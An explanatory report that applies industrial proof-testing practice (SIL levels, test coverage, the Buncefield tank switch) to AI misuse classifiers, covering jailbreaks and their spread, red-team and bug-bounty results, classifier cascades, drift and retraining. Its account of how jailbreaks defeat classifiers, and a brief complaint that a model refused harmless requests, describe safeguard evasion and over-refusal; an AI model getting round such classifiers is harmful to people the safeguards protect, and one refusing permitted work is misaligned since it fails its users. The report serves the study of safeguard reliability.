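# Proof testing and rapid-response retraining of AI misuse classifiers

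## Credited safety layers and misuse classifiers

Proof testing is the periodic testing of a safety device to find hidden faults before the device is needed. An emergency valve at a refinery, for example, may stay open for years. Unless operators close it periodically as a test, they won't discover that rust has seized it until they need it to close. In their risk calculations, engineers in the oil, gas and chemical industries credit a safety function with a stated reduction in risk only while these tests show that it still works.

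Companies that develop AI models now rely on misuse classifiers, which have a similar weakness. A misuse classifier is a separate model that screens the requests people send to an AI system, or the system's responses, and blocks those it classifies as helping with serious harm. Some users find ways past it and share them, and the developer then has to retrain it. Rapid response is a quick form of this retraining, in which the developer updates the classifier soon after a new attack appears, using a few examples of the attack.

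### Multiplying the layers

Process engineers use layer of protection analysis to work out how much protection a plant needs. The analysis starts with an initiating event, such as the failure of a control loop, and an estimate of how many times a year it will happen. Each occurrence places a demand on the safeguards, meaning that a safety function has to act. The chance that the function fails to act is its probability of failure on demand (PFD). The yearly frequency of the accident is the yearly frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the PFD of every layer between the event and the accident.

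*Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, a set of training slides from the engineering firm Kenexis, uses a distillation column as an example. A control loop malfunctions about once in ten years (0.1 a year) and lets pressure build up. A relief valve protects the column, with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01. So the column ruptures 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in a thousand years. The target is once in 100,000 years, which is 100 times less often, so the plant has to add a safety function that fails on no more than one demand in 100.

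Engineers usually turn the PFD upside down and speak of the risk reduction factor, which is one divided by it. A PFD of 0.01 is a factor of 100. Strictly, the figure they invert is an average over time, PFDavg, because a valve that passed its test yesterday is likelier to work than one that nobody has touched for eleven months. The international standards sort safety functions by this figure into four safety integrity levels, or SILs:

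| Level | PFDavg | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

These bands apply to functions that sit idle and face a demand about once a year at most. For functions in constant use, the standards use dangerous failures per hour instead. A classifier on a popular AI system is surely in constant use, but a factor still makes sense for it if each harmful request counts as a demand. The PFD is then the share of harmful requests that get through. The hard part is deciding which harmful requests to count.

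### What earns credit

Credit is the risk reduction that a calculation may claim for a safeguard, and not every useful safeguard receives it. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), written by the UK's Process Safety Leadership Group after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, sets rules for petrol tanks that might overflow. Under these rules, a protection layer must be effective, independent and auditable to receive credit.

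An effective layer can detect the danger, determine what to do about it and do it in time, without help from another layer. A high-level alarm on a tank does not qualify by itself, because it does not shut a valve.

Multiplying the layers' PFDs is valid only if the layers are independent. If two layers share a sensor, a valve or an operator, one fault can disable both, and multiplying their PFDs counts the same protection twice. In the simplest version of the method, the engineer merges them into one layer. In a looser version, the engineer can count the plant's ordinary control system as a layer even where its own failure could have started the incident, but the factor is capped at ten and the engineer must show that the overlap does not matter much.

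For auditability, the Leadership Group wanted tests to establish that a layer still works as its designers intended. It also wanted to know how the layer could get worse, what to check to find out, how often to check, and how anyone would know that the checks really happen. According to *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals*, an abstract for a chemical engineers' conference, engineers normally settle the effectiveness and independence of an independent protection layer (IPL) during the analysis, but auditability often waits until somebody has to carry out the audit, if an audit happens at all.

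Kenexis tells engineers not to count preventive maintenance as a layer. Maintenance preserves the factor already credited to a layer but adds none of its own. Retraining a misuse classifier is maintenance in this sense.

### Where the classifier sits

A developer can check for misuse before the model answers, while it answers, or afterwards. An input classifier reads the request and can block it before the model starts. Anthropic's earlier system paired one with an output classifier, which read the response without seeing the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could exploit that gap. They replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and then checks the answer against it in small batches as the model writes. When human testers attacked both systems, they found about half as many serious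 vulnerabilities per query in the new classifier alone as in the older pair. They found only two in the new classifier, so this ratio is imprecise.

The exchange classifier also took about 50% more computation to run, so Cunningham and colleagues put a lighter screen in front of it. In their final design, a linear probe (a very small classifier that reads numbers the protected model already computes internally) checks all the traffic and passes on whatever looks suspicious. A stronger combination of probe and separate classifier then decides. The whole arrangement needs less than a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computation.

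A two-stage classifier cascade counts as one layer for the purposes of credit, because the system blocks a request only if both stages flag it, so a miss at either stage lets the request through. In a plant with two relief valves, each big enough for the job, either can save the vessel. Suppose each stage misses 5% of harmful requests, independently of the other. Two separate layers with those miss rates would let through 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, while the cascade lets through nearly 10%. The cascade costs less to run and wrongly blocks fewer requests, but the developer has to make the first stage sensitive enough to pass on almost everything harmful.

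*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that Anthropic runs after the model has answered. The system appends a short instruction to the conversation, and the same model rates the exchange for harm and assigns it a priority for human review. By the Leadership Group's standard, this check is closer to the alarm than to the valve, because it can send a reviewer to look but cannot take back the answer. It has also helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

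Separate safeguards can still reinforce one another, and the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) argues for layering them because every current technique is flawed. How much protection the layers add depends on whether they fail independently. The sample code in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) multiplies the miss rates of successive safeguards, as a process engineer would, and a comment notes that this assumes independence. According to the accompanying text, however, layers built from the same model family fail together, so the assumption does not hold for them.

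Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, puts this into a formula. Let γ be the chance of a common cause that could defeat every layer at once, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the miss rates of two layers the rest of the time. The chance that both miss is then at most γ + (1 − γ)ε₁ε₂. If γ is zero, two layers that each miss one request in ten together reduce misses by a factor of 100. If γ is 0.05, the guaranteed factor falls to about 17, and an equally good third layer raises it only to about 20. Shared training data or a shared base model would be such a cause, and Eslamimehr wants developers to estimate γ from attack exercises before they make any claims about the stack.

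### Two kinds of error

A classifier scores each input, and the system blocks inputs that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold lets fewer harmful inputs through but blocks more harmless ones. The false-negative rate, which is the share of harmful inputs the classifier lets through, corresponds to the PFD. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it blocks.

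False positives determine whether customers will tolerate the safeguard. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's earlier system refused 0.38% of production traffic, and that refusal rate and the system's computing cost limited its use. Their new system flagged 0.05% in a trial on live traffic, or 500 requests per million compared with 3,800 refused by the earlier system.

False negatives are harder to count because someone has to know that an input was harmful to record a miss. Zhang and colleagues report that, with the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Treated as PFDs, the miss rates are 0.22 and 0.06, or risk reduction factors of about 4.5 and 17. Neither figure includes harmful conversations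 that the stronger classifier also missed.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI system that gets harmful help despite its safeguards. Many jailbreaks work for only one or a few requests, while a universal jailbreak works for a whole class of harmful requests. Researchers define "universal" differently. Cunningham and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it works consistently on a majority of the test questions in one domain, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, use a stricter definition that requires an automatic or trivially easy procedure for turning any question into a prompt that gets the answer an unrestricted model would give.

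The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has drafted a scale for grading jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a jailbreak scores zero for scope if it works for only one action or target, and three if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack.

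Scope matters because a failure rate averaged over all queries understates the risk from an attacker who already has a working prompt. In the tests of Anthropic's earlier pair of classifiers, people sent 695,000 queries and found 13 serious holes, each of which worked on more than five of the eight target questions. Dividing 13 by 695,000 gives an apparent PFD of about 0.00002, a risk reduction factor of some 53,000, which would put the classifier in SIL 4. Engineers should not accept that figure, because it treats each query as an independent demand. Overpressure in a vessel is no more likely on a day when the relief valve is stuck, but an attacker who finds a working prompt can use it again and pass it on. Four of the 13 holes worked on all eight questions, and for anyone who holds such a prompt the PFD is close to 1 until the developer finds and closes the hole.

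Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, shows how much a safeguard's measured performance depends on the test. Its cybersecurity safeguards have two stages. A probe checks the model's internal activations, and a classifier then decides on whatever the probe flags. When the safeguards trigger, the system blocks the task or hands it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, the safeguards blocked every offensive task in tests where nobody tried to evade them. An automated attacker that had up to 400 turns and could rewind whenever it was blocked had an attack success rate (the share of attempts that obtain a harmful response) of 5.4%, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. In a public bug bounty, outsiders made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak,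 but two jailbreaks worked on particular, simpler tasks.

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got further. They took a few hours to develop a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and about two days to extend it to multi-step malicious actions, though they did not complete a long attack. The institute cautioned that it had little time to test and that these times do not measure how robust Fable is relative to other models. Security researchers complained that Fable also refused harmless requests; one at IBM wrote that it would not even read a blog post.

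One could derive a reduction factor of 18 or 19 from the automated attacks. The bounty suggests a much larger factor, while the institute's result suggests that the reduction might be very small on some tasks for a capable attacker with a few days to spare. All three estimates are for safeguards at launch. Clymer and colleagues sketch a safety case (a structured argument that a system's risk stays below some threshold) that requires safeguards to "maintain effectiveness for the duration of the deployment", and they warn that effectiveness can change after release as the pool of adversaries grows. Fable 5 had a new classifier by 1 July, which blocked one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

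A chemical plant manager can defend a risk reduction factor of 100 with a test record of dates, faults and repairs. If an AI developer credits a classifier with a factor of 100 at launch, what evidence would justify the same figure six months later?

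## How proof tests keep an industrial safety function's credit

The plant manager's record of dates, faults and repairs can justify a factor of 100 because a short calculation links the factor to the time between tests. The calculation starts from the rate of dangerous undetected failures, which are faults, such as a seized valve, that disable a safety function without any sign until a test or an emergency. Proof tests are meant to find these faults. Automatic checks in modern electronics detect other faults within seconds and raise an alarm, so a crew can repair them straight away.

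### The sawtooth

Suppose dangerous undetected failures occur at a constant rate λ. In any short stretch of time dt, a working function then has a chance λ dt of failing, however old it is. The chance that it still works at a time t after its last test is e^(−λt), so the chance that it has failed is

PFD(t) = 1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt

The approximation is good while λt stays below about 0.1. The PFD is zero just after a test, because the crew has either seen the function work or repaired it. It then rises in nearly a straight line, reaching λT at the next test, at time T, when it drops back to zero. A plot over several years therefore has a sawtooth shape.

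An emergency may come at any point between two tests, so the risk calculation uses the average height of a tooth. A straight line from zero to λT has an average of half its peak:

PFDavg ≈ λT/2

Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*, give another explanation for the halving, which is that a fault occurs on average midway between tests and so stays hidden for half the interval. The probability that the function fails when needed always peaks at twice its average. A function credited with a risk reduction factor of 100 therefore has a factor of 50 on the day before a test.

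In their example, a function's sensor, logic and valve together have 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous undetected failures per hour, or about one in 71 years. With yearly tests, 8,760 hours apart, λT is 0.014 and PFDavg is 0.0070.

| Time between tests | PFDavg | PFD just before a test | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.0070 | 0.014 | 143 |
| 2 years | 0.014 | 0.028 | 71 |
| 5 years | 0.035 | 0.070 | 29 |
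| 10 years | 0.070 | 0.14 | 14 |

The equipment is the same in every row, but moving from yearly to two-yearly tests lowers the function from SIL 2 to SIL 1. (The approximation is less accurate in the ten-year row, where λt passes 0.1, but it errs on the safe side, since the exact average is 0.067.) Solving the formula for T gives the longest interval that a given credit allows. For a factor of 100, λT/2 must not exceed 0.01, so this function needs a test at least every 12,500 hours, or about 17 months.

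The rate λ comes from experience with similar equipment. Green and Bell describe 750 identical devices that ran for ten years and had 52 failures in total, 38 safe and 14 dangerous. Dividing 14 by the 65.7 million hours of running time gives a dangerous failure rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. With ten failures or fewer, this division is too crude, and engineers use a statistical method that allows for the small sample.

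Test results can lead a site to revise this figure. A site with 100 functions like the one in the table should find one or two of them broken in each yearly round. If it keeps finding five, the assumed λ is too low and every factor calculated from it is too high. Green and Bell would generally revise the rate only when experience is worse than assumed, so a run of clean tests does not increase the credit.

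### What the formula takes for granted

The calculation behind the credit assumes a constant failure rate. Control Global's *SIS* (2018), a trade-magazine guide to testing safety instrumented systems, notes that erosion, corrosion, blocked pipes and sticking valves depend on time and plant conditions, so this assumption introduces an error. Engineers limit the error by replacing or rebuilding devices before they wear out.

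The PFD returns to zero after a test only if the test finds every dangerous fault and the repair restores the function to as-new condition. Otherwise, each test interval starts with a higher PFD than the one before.

Using the average also requires demands to be independent of faults. An emergency must be as likely in the first week after a test as in the last week before the next one, and no more likely when the valve is stuck than when it works. A hard frost that jams the valve and also raises the pressure would break this condition, and so would an attacker who looks for the fault.

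Even when all of this holds, λ covers only random hardware failures, such as a spring breaking unpredictably. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, separates these from systematic failures, which have a definite cause such as a design mistake, a software bug or a wrong operating procedure. Only a change to the design or the procedure removes a systematic failure. Goteti writes in *How and When Do I Validate, Proof Test and Re-Validate My SIS* that engineers have no mathematical way to put a rate on these failures. A bug is present in every copy of a device from the first day, rather than building up over time like rust. Instead of a rate, the standards use a four-level scale of confidence in how carefully the maker avoided such errors. A PFDavg of 0.007 therefore covers only random hardware failures. If somebody programmed the wrong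 trip level, the function will fail on every demand, which λ does not reflect.

### Faults that the test misses

Few proof tests find every fault. Green and Bell note that the crew may test the function when the plant is not running normally, leave out the narrow pipes that carry pressure to a sensor and can become blocked, or watch a valve close without checking that it seals. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), adds in *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* that testing would destroy some components, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions, and that testing others would expose workers to high pressure or toxic materials.

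Proof-test coverage, written C, is the share of dangerous undetected failures that a test would reveal. The failure rate then splits in two. Faults that the test can find occur at the rate Cλ and last until the next test. The remaining faults occur at the rate (1 − C)λ and last until somebody replaces the device or overhauls it completely, at the end of what engineers call its mission time, M. Each part has its own sawtooth, and the averages add:

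PFDavg ≈ CλT/2 + (1 − C)λM/2

Take the same function with a mission time of 15 years:

| Coverage | Test interval | PFDavg | Risk reduction factor | Share of PFDavg from faults the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 year | 0.0070 | 143 | 0% |
| 90% | 1 year | 0.017 | 59 | 63% |
| 70% | 1 year | 0.036 | 27 | 87% |
| 70% | 1 month | 0.032 | 31 | 99% |

A test that misses 30% of the faults cuts the factor from 143 to 27. Testing twelve times as often hardly helps, because the extra tests look for the same 70% of faults. Better coverage or an earlier overhaul would help much more. According to Control Global, the missed faults account for most of the probability of failure once (1 − C)M exceeds CT, which for 70% coverage and yearly tests happens after about two years and four months. The article calls it bad engineering practice to make up for poor coverage with frequent partial tests,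 and suggests coverage above 95% as a typical target.

The 15-year average also flatters the function late in its life. Just before the overhaul, its PFD is about 0.073, a factor of 14.

*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the regulator HSE, shows the same limit for a single valve. The crew can close the valve completely only when the plant shuts down, every four years. The valve's dangerous failure rate is 0.016 a year, so its PFDavg is 0.016 × 4/2 = 0.032, a risk reduction factor of 31. Every three months the crew can also move the valve while the plant runs, typically by 10 to 20% of its travel. This partial test reveals a stuck valve or a solenoid that fails to vent, which together account for 0.009 failures a year, but it cannot show whether the valve would close fully. PFDavg falls to 0.015, a factor of 66. Even if the crew repeated the partial test every hour, PFDavg would still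 be 0.014, because the other 0.007 failures a year could go undetected for up to four years, until the shutdown.

HSE also recommends that the number of demands per year multiplied by the test interval in years be much less than one, so that tests reveal faults before emergencies do. With one demand every ten years and yearly tests, the product is 0.1. For faults that only the overhaul would reveal, the interval is 15 years and the product is 1.5, so an emergency will probably reveal them first.

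A device with low proof-test coverage can be safer than one with high coverage. exida, a functional-safety consultancy, compares two products that each have 100 dangerous failures per billion hours. In the first, automatic checks catch 10 and the proof test finds 72 of the other 90, a coverage of 80%. In the second, automatic checks catch 90 and the proof test finds 2 of the other 10, a coverage of 20%. The second product is safer because only 8 of its failures escape both checks, against 18 for the first. The comparison depends on (1 − C)λ, the rate of failures that neither check finds.

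The electronics seldom limit the factor because they check themselves automatically. In an example from Goteti, a safety controller has 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, and its own checks catch 99% of them within three seconds. The proof test has to find the remaining 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, and even with ten years between tests, λT/2 is only about 0.00005. (Goteti prints twice that figure because he leaves out the division by two.) Valves have no comparable self-check, so somebody has to move them to test them.

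Analysts estimate coverage rather than measure it directly, and the estimates are uncertain. They usually list the ways each part of a device could fail and judge whether the test would reveal each failure. Control Global says the resulting percentage is commonly "simply an educated guess by the analyst". Kriescher (2025), in *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes*, estimated the coverage of tests on emergency shutdown valves with this method and with one that models the experts' uncertainty. The two estimates differed by up to 3% for tests that close the valve fully and by up to 22% for partial tests. Kriescher argues that the newer estimates would let operators double the usual test intervals, from six months to a year for partial tests and from one year to two for full ones.

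If the 15-year example overstated coverage by that much, with a true value of 55% instead of 70%, the factor would be about 20 instead of 27. A plant that doubles its test intervals because of a better coverage estimate depends on that estimate being right.

### Repairs, bypasses and late tests

After a test finds a fault, the fault remains until the crew repairs it. The formulas in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) therefore add the mean repair time to half the test interval, so that PFDavg ≈ λ(T/2 + repair time). For the example function with yearly tests, a three-day repair lowers the risk reduction factor from 143 to 140, and a nine-month wait for a new part would lower it to 57. Even 57 understates the danger during the wait, because the function is known to have failed, so its PFD is 1 and it gives no protection to a plant that keeps running.

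Tests themselves can take the function out of service. Green and Bell cost out a five-hour test for which the plant has to stop. Eight hours of lost production at £17,000 an hour, plus labour and equipment, comes to about £137,550. With figures like that, operators want to test less often or to test while the plant runs. But if they bypass the function for five hours during each test and keep the plant running, the function is missing for 5/T of the time, with T in hours, and this adds to PFDavg:

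PFDavg ≈ λT/2 + 5/T

With yearly tests the total is 0.0076, a factor of 132. Monthly tests lower it only to 0.0074, because the function is then switched off for five hours every month. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which here means testing every 2,500 hours, or about every three and a half months. The total is then 0.004, a factor of 250, and testing more often than that makes the plant less safe.

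A technician can also leave a working function disabled, for example by forgetting to reopen a valve to the sensor. Control Global attributes such errors to procedures that are too long or confusing, poor training and faulty test equipment, and recommends that technicians sign off each step. If one test in 200 ends this way and the next test finds the mistake, the function is disabled for one interval in 200, which adds 0.005 to PFDavg. With yearly tests, this lowers the risk reduction factor from 143 to about 83. Testing more often does not remove this term, because every interval begins with the same 1-in-200 chance, so the factor can never rise above 200.

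Plants also postpone tests, often because a shutdown has slipped. The designer's PFDavg assumes a test interval, lifetime and procedure. *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, a paper from the instrument maker Yokogawa, explains that the maintenance an operator does or skips changes the real figure. The operator has to recalculate with the actual interval. If the yearly test of the example function slips by six months, PFDavg over the 18 months is 0.0105, a risk reduction factor of 95, and just before the late test the factor is 48. The distillation column in the earlier example needed a factor of 100, so its operator would have to find the missing protection elsewhere until the test, or stop the column.

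### What IEC 61511 and the HSE require

The process industries work under IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511, which applies the same approach to process plants. According to Wood's *What is Good Practice for the Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems*, the standards require robust design, verification and routine proof testing for any instrumented system meant to reduce risk by more than a factor of ten. IEC 61511's definition of a proof test also includes the repair, which should return the system to as-new condition or as near to it as is practical.

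The operator must base the proof test interval on a calculation. Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* (2019) quotes the 2003 edition of the standard, under which the frequency "shall be as decided using the PFDavg calculation". The 2016 edition adds that the calculation has to describe the system as installed, in its real operating environment. Operators commonly set the interval by the shutdown calendar without checking whether the claimed factor still holds, which the standard doesn't allow.

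A manufacturer's manual may call for yearly proof tests where the calculation allows two years between them. Risknowlogy advises following the law first, then the manual, then the calculation, and adopting whichever requires the most frequent tests. It reasons that the calculation depends on uncertain failure data, while the manufacturer knows the product best.

Records matter as much as the tests. Green and Bell want each record to show who did the test, when, and with which calibrated equipment. It should also show the device's condition before and after the test, and whether the function would have worked in an emergency. They want the crew to test each device before cleaning or adjusting it, because a technician who frees a sticking valve and then tests it records a pass and destroys the evidence of a failure. A reviewer with the authority to order repairs then looks for gradual changes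 between tests, such as a sensor's trip point creeping upwards. If the test equipment turns out to be faulty, the crew has to recheck the devices they tested with it.

Goteti recommends a complete functional test of every safety function after a firmware update or a modification to any one of them, to check for unintended effects on other functions.

In Britain, HSE inspectors compare a plant's testing with these standards. HSE expects the operator to show by calculation that the average PFD is low enough for the risk reduction the plant needs, using assumptions about component reliability, test interval, coverage and repair time that the site meets. Operators of major hazard sites also have to submit a safety report. According to HSE's *Discipline guidance* for the staff who assess these reports, a report should state the proof-test frequency and how the operator derived it, and justify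 any departure from the standards in that derivation.

HSE has noticed that operators often test at the specified interval, but the tests sometimes miss some kinds of failure. The records then show the right dates, but the claimed risk reduction factor is too high if the calculation assumed a complete test.

### The switch at Buncefield

On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began to flow by pipeline into Tank 912, a six-million-litre tank at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire. A gauge measured the level, showed it on a screen in the control room and was set to trigger three alarms in turn as the tank filled. An independent high-level switch, positioned above those alarm levels, was supposed to sound a final alarm and close the pipeline valves automatically.

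*Buncefield*, the official investigation report that HSE and the Environment Agency published in 2011 as the Competent Authority, describes what happened next. The gauge stuck at 03:05, so the screen showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. None of the three alarms could sound, because all of them relied on that gauge. The high-level switch did not respond either. At 05:37 petrol began to spill from vents in the roof, and in the still air a vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across. At 06:01 somebody pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably set off the explosion. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by then. The fire burned for five days. Over 40 people were injured, but nobody died, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday.

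The switch was less than eighteen months old and had undergone periodic tests. When the floating lid on the petrol rose far enough to lift a weight hanging inside the tank, a magnet moved up and triggered the alarm circuit. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had added a lever on the outside for testing. Raising the lever lifted the magnet and simulated a full tank. In normal service a padlock had to hold the lever horizontal, because the switch could not respond to the petrol if the lever dropped any lower. The low position was useful only where a switch had to detect a low level, so it had no purpose on Tank 912.

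Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that maintained the switch, installed it without the padlock. Its staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering. TAV had not explained what the padlock was really for, and nobody at the depot knew that it had to go back on after a test. So after each test the technicians left the lever loose, either in the position that disabled the switch or free to fall into it.

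In the formula's terms, almost every test at Buncefield introduced a dangerous undetected failure that the next test could not find. The technician began by raising the lever, which lifted the magnet out of its disabled position, so the alarm sounded as it should. When the technician let go, the fault returned. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), maintenance tests indicated that the switch worked, while operating staff said otherwise. The real risk reduction factor was close to 1, whatever a calculation from λT/2 might have given, and monthly or even daily tests would not have raised it. A technician who noted the lever's position before touching it and again before leaving might have seen the problem.

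The rest of the depot's maintenance was no better. The gauge on Tank 912 had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service at the end of August, roughly once a week. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again. They did not reliably log the fault, so the operations manager did not know how often it happened. Staff knew in April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 did not work, but they kept using the tank, and Motherwell did not fit the new switch until 1 July. Tank 911, a busy petrol tank, had run for at least nine months without a working switch. The Competent Authority found that the unreliability of the gauge and the switch made the depot rely more on each to make up for the other, and that no manager had examined the two together.

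The criminal courts convicted five companies and fined TAV and Motherwell £1,000 each. Hertfordshire Oil Storage, which operated the site, was fined £1 million for failing to take all measures necessary to prevent a major accident. TAV has since added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal.

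## How misuse classifiers lose effectiveness, and what scheduled retraining recovers

A misuse classifier does not degrade physically, whereas rust, worn springs and blocked pipes can disable a plant's safety functions. The classifier's weights, the numbers that the developer adjusts during training, stay the same until the developer replaces them, so a request that it blocks in March would get the same score in December. If it misses more harmful requests in December, people are sending different requests, or the developer has changed the model or product around it.

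A formula shows how the miss rate can rise while the weights stay fixed. Sort the harmful requests by the jailbreak that each one uses. Let mᵢ be the share of requests using jailbreak i that the classifier misses, and let wᵢ(t) be the share of all harmful requests at time t that use this jailbreak. The false-negative rate is then

FNR(t) = Σ wᵢ(t) mᵢ

Each miss rate mᵢ stays constant as long as nobody changes the weights, the blocking threshold or the guarded model, so the overall miss rate changes only when the mix of jailbreaks does. Suppose a classifier misses 0.2% of harmful requests that use familiar jailbreaks and 60% of those that use a new one. When the new jailbreak accounts for 1% of harmful requests, the classifier misses 0.8% overall, a risk reduction factor of 125. The factor falls to about 16 when the new jailbreak's share reaches 10%, and to about 3 when it reaches 50%.

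### Drift, discovery, spread and product changes

Drift is a gradual change in the inputs a classifier receives, which makes its training data less representative. It happens partly because developers train newer models to refuse popular jailbreaks, so users move on to others, as Piet, Chow and colleagues observe in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (2025). Drift is the closest counterpart to rust among the things that weaken a classifier, because it is slow and researchers can measure how quickly the miss rate rises. A developer can use that measurement to choose a retraining interval. However, the failure rate λ describes how often a valve stops working, while a drifting classifier still blocks most harmful requests but misses a growing share.

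People can discover a new jailbreak without any change in the classifier or its usual traffic. The weakness is in every copy from launch, like the software bugs that IEC 61511 counts as systematic failures. Engineers estimate the failure rate λ from running hours, but those matter much less for a jailbreak than how long people spend looking for one and how skilled they are. The same classifier may well lose its protection sooner in front of a model that more people want to misuse.

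Jailbreaks spread after they are discovered. From early 2023 to 2024, a website called JailbreakChat collected universal jailbreaks, and users voted for the ones that worked. Someone who could never have found a jailbreak could copy the most popular one and use it for their own request. In the formula, discovery adds a jailbreak with a high m and a tiny w, and spread then raises w. Hardware faults don't spread this way, since a valve that seizes at one refinery has no effect on the valves at the next.

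One shared jailbreak also defeats every copy of the classifier at once, because the developer runs the same weights on every server. By contrast, a site with 100 of the safety functions described earlier expects to find one or two broken in a yearly round of tests, while the other 98 or 99 still protect their vessels. The long-run average failure rate could be the same in both cases, even though the classifier's copies all fail together.

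The repair also reaches every copy at once, because a developer can replace the weights everywhere in one update, while a crew has to visit each valve. This advantage disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) notes that the developer can no longer patch such a model, and that whoever runs it can switch off the separate monitors.

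Changes to the guarded model or the product can weaken a classifier even if users' behavior stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that, like Anthropic's probes, read the model's internal activations. OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. If a developer updated the model but kept the old classifier, the activations it reads would no longer have the meaning they had in training, and every m in the formula could change at once.

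A classifier that reads only text avoids this problem but may still become less effective when the model is upgraded. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a more capable model may be easier to attack if its developer does not improve the defences to match, for instance because a weaker monitor cannot follow everything the model understands. The institute also warns that new forms of access, such as letting customers fine-tune a model or use an interface that lacks some of the safeguards, may create further vulnerabilities.

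A new model can also make a missed request less dangerous, because the model itself may be more likely to refuse it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the previous generation. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also rates Astra as the company's first model with a "Critical" level of cyber capability, so the requests that succeed could do more harm.

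Developers know in advance when a product change will happen, unlike drift or discovery, so they can test for its effects before release. For Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and then ran new rounds of automated attacks. This resembles the complete functional test that Goteti recommends after a firmware update.

### Measuring drift

To measure drift, researchers need dated examples of harmful and harmless requests. The best source would be the traffic that AI companies receive, but privacy restrictions keep researchers from using it. Piet and colleagues instead built a dataset from public sources, JailbreaksOverTime, which contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries from February to December 2023.

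About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat. The Internet Archive had saved 188 snapshots of the site, which record each jailbreak's votes over time, and 76 distinct jailbreaks fitted the study's scope. The site did not record how many people used each jailbreak, so Piet and colleagues simulated usage by drawing ten at random for each day. Each draw was equally likely to follow a rule for novices, who favour jailbreaks with the most votes, or a rule for experienced users, who favour those gaining votes fastest.

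The other 900 jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, a dataset that other researchers gathered from forums and prompt-sharing sites. Its labels were too unreliable to use, so the team cut 2,674 prompts down to 900 with keyword searches and manual checks. Most of the jailbreaks lacked a harmful request, so the team added a different one to each of those to prevent a detector from succeeding by memorising the requests. The benign queries come from WildChat, a log of conversations with a public chatbot. The team ran these queries through a language model, manually checked the 1,200 that produced toxic answers, and found 54 more jailbreaks among them.

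The detector was Llama 3.2, a small Meta language model with three billion parameters, which the team trained to separate jailbreaks from benign queries by reading only the prompt. They trained it on the first month of data, with correct labels, and left it unchanged for the other nine months. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, its false-negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. If each jailbreak counts as a demand, the risk reduction factor fell from 500 to 18.

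In the last month, the detector missed 5.5% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but only 2.5% at a rate of 1%. A rate of 1% would be hard to accept in a product, since a refusal rate of 0.38% already limited the use of Anthropic's earlier classifiers. The results at 0.1% are therefore more relevant to developers.

Developers of malware detectors encountered drift earlier. *TESSERACT* (2018) showed that a common way of testing Android malware detectors hid their real performance. Researchers had mixed apps from different years and split them at random into training and test sets, so a detector could learn from apps newer than the ones it was tested on. *TESSERACT* instead requires the training apps to predate the test apps and scores a detector over the whole period after training.

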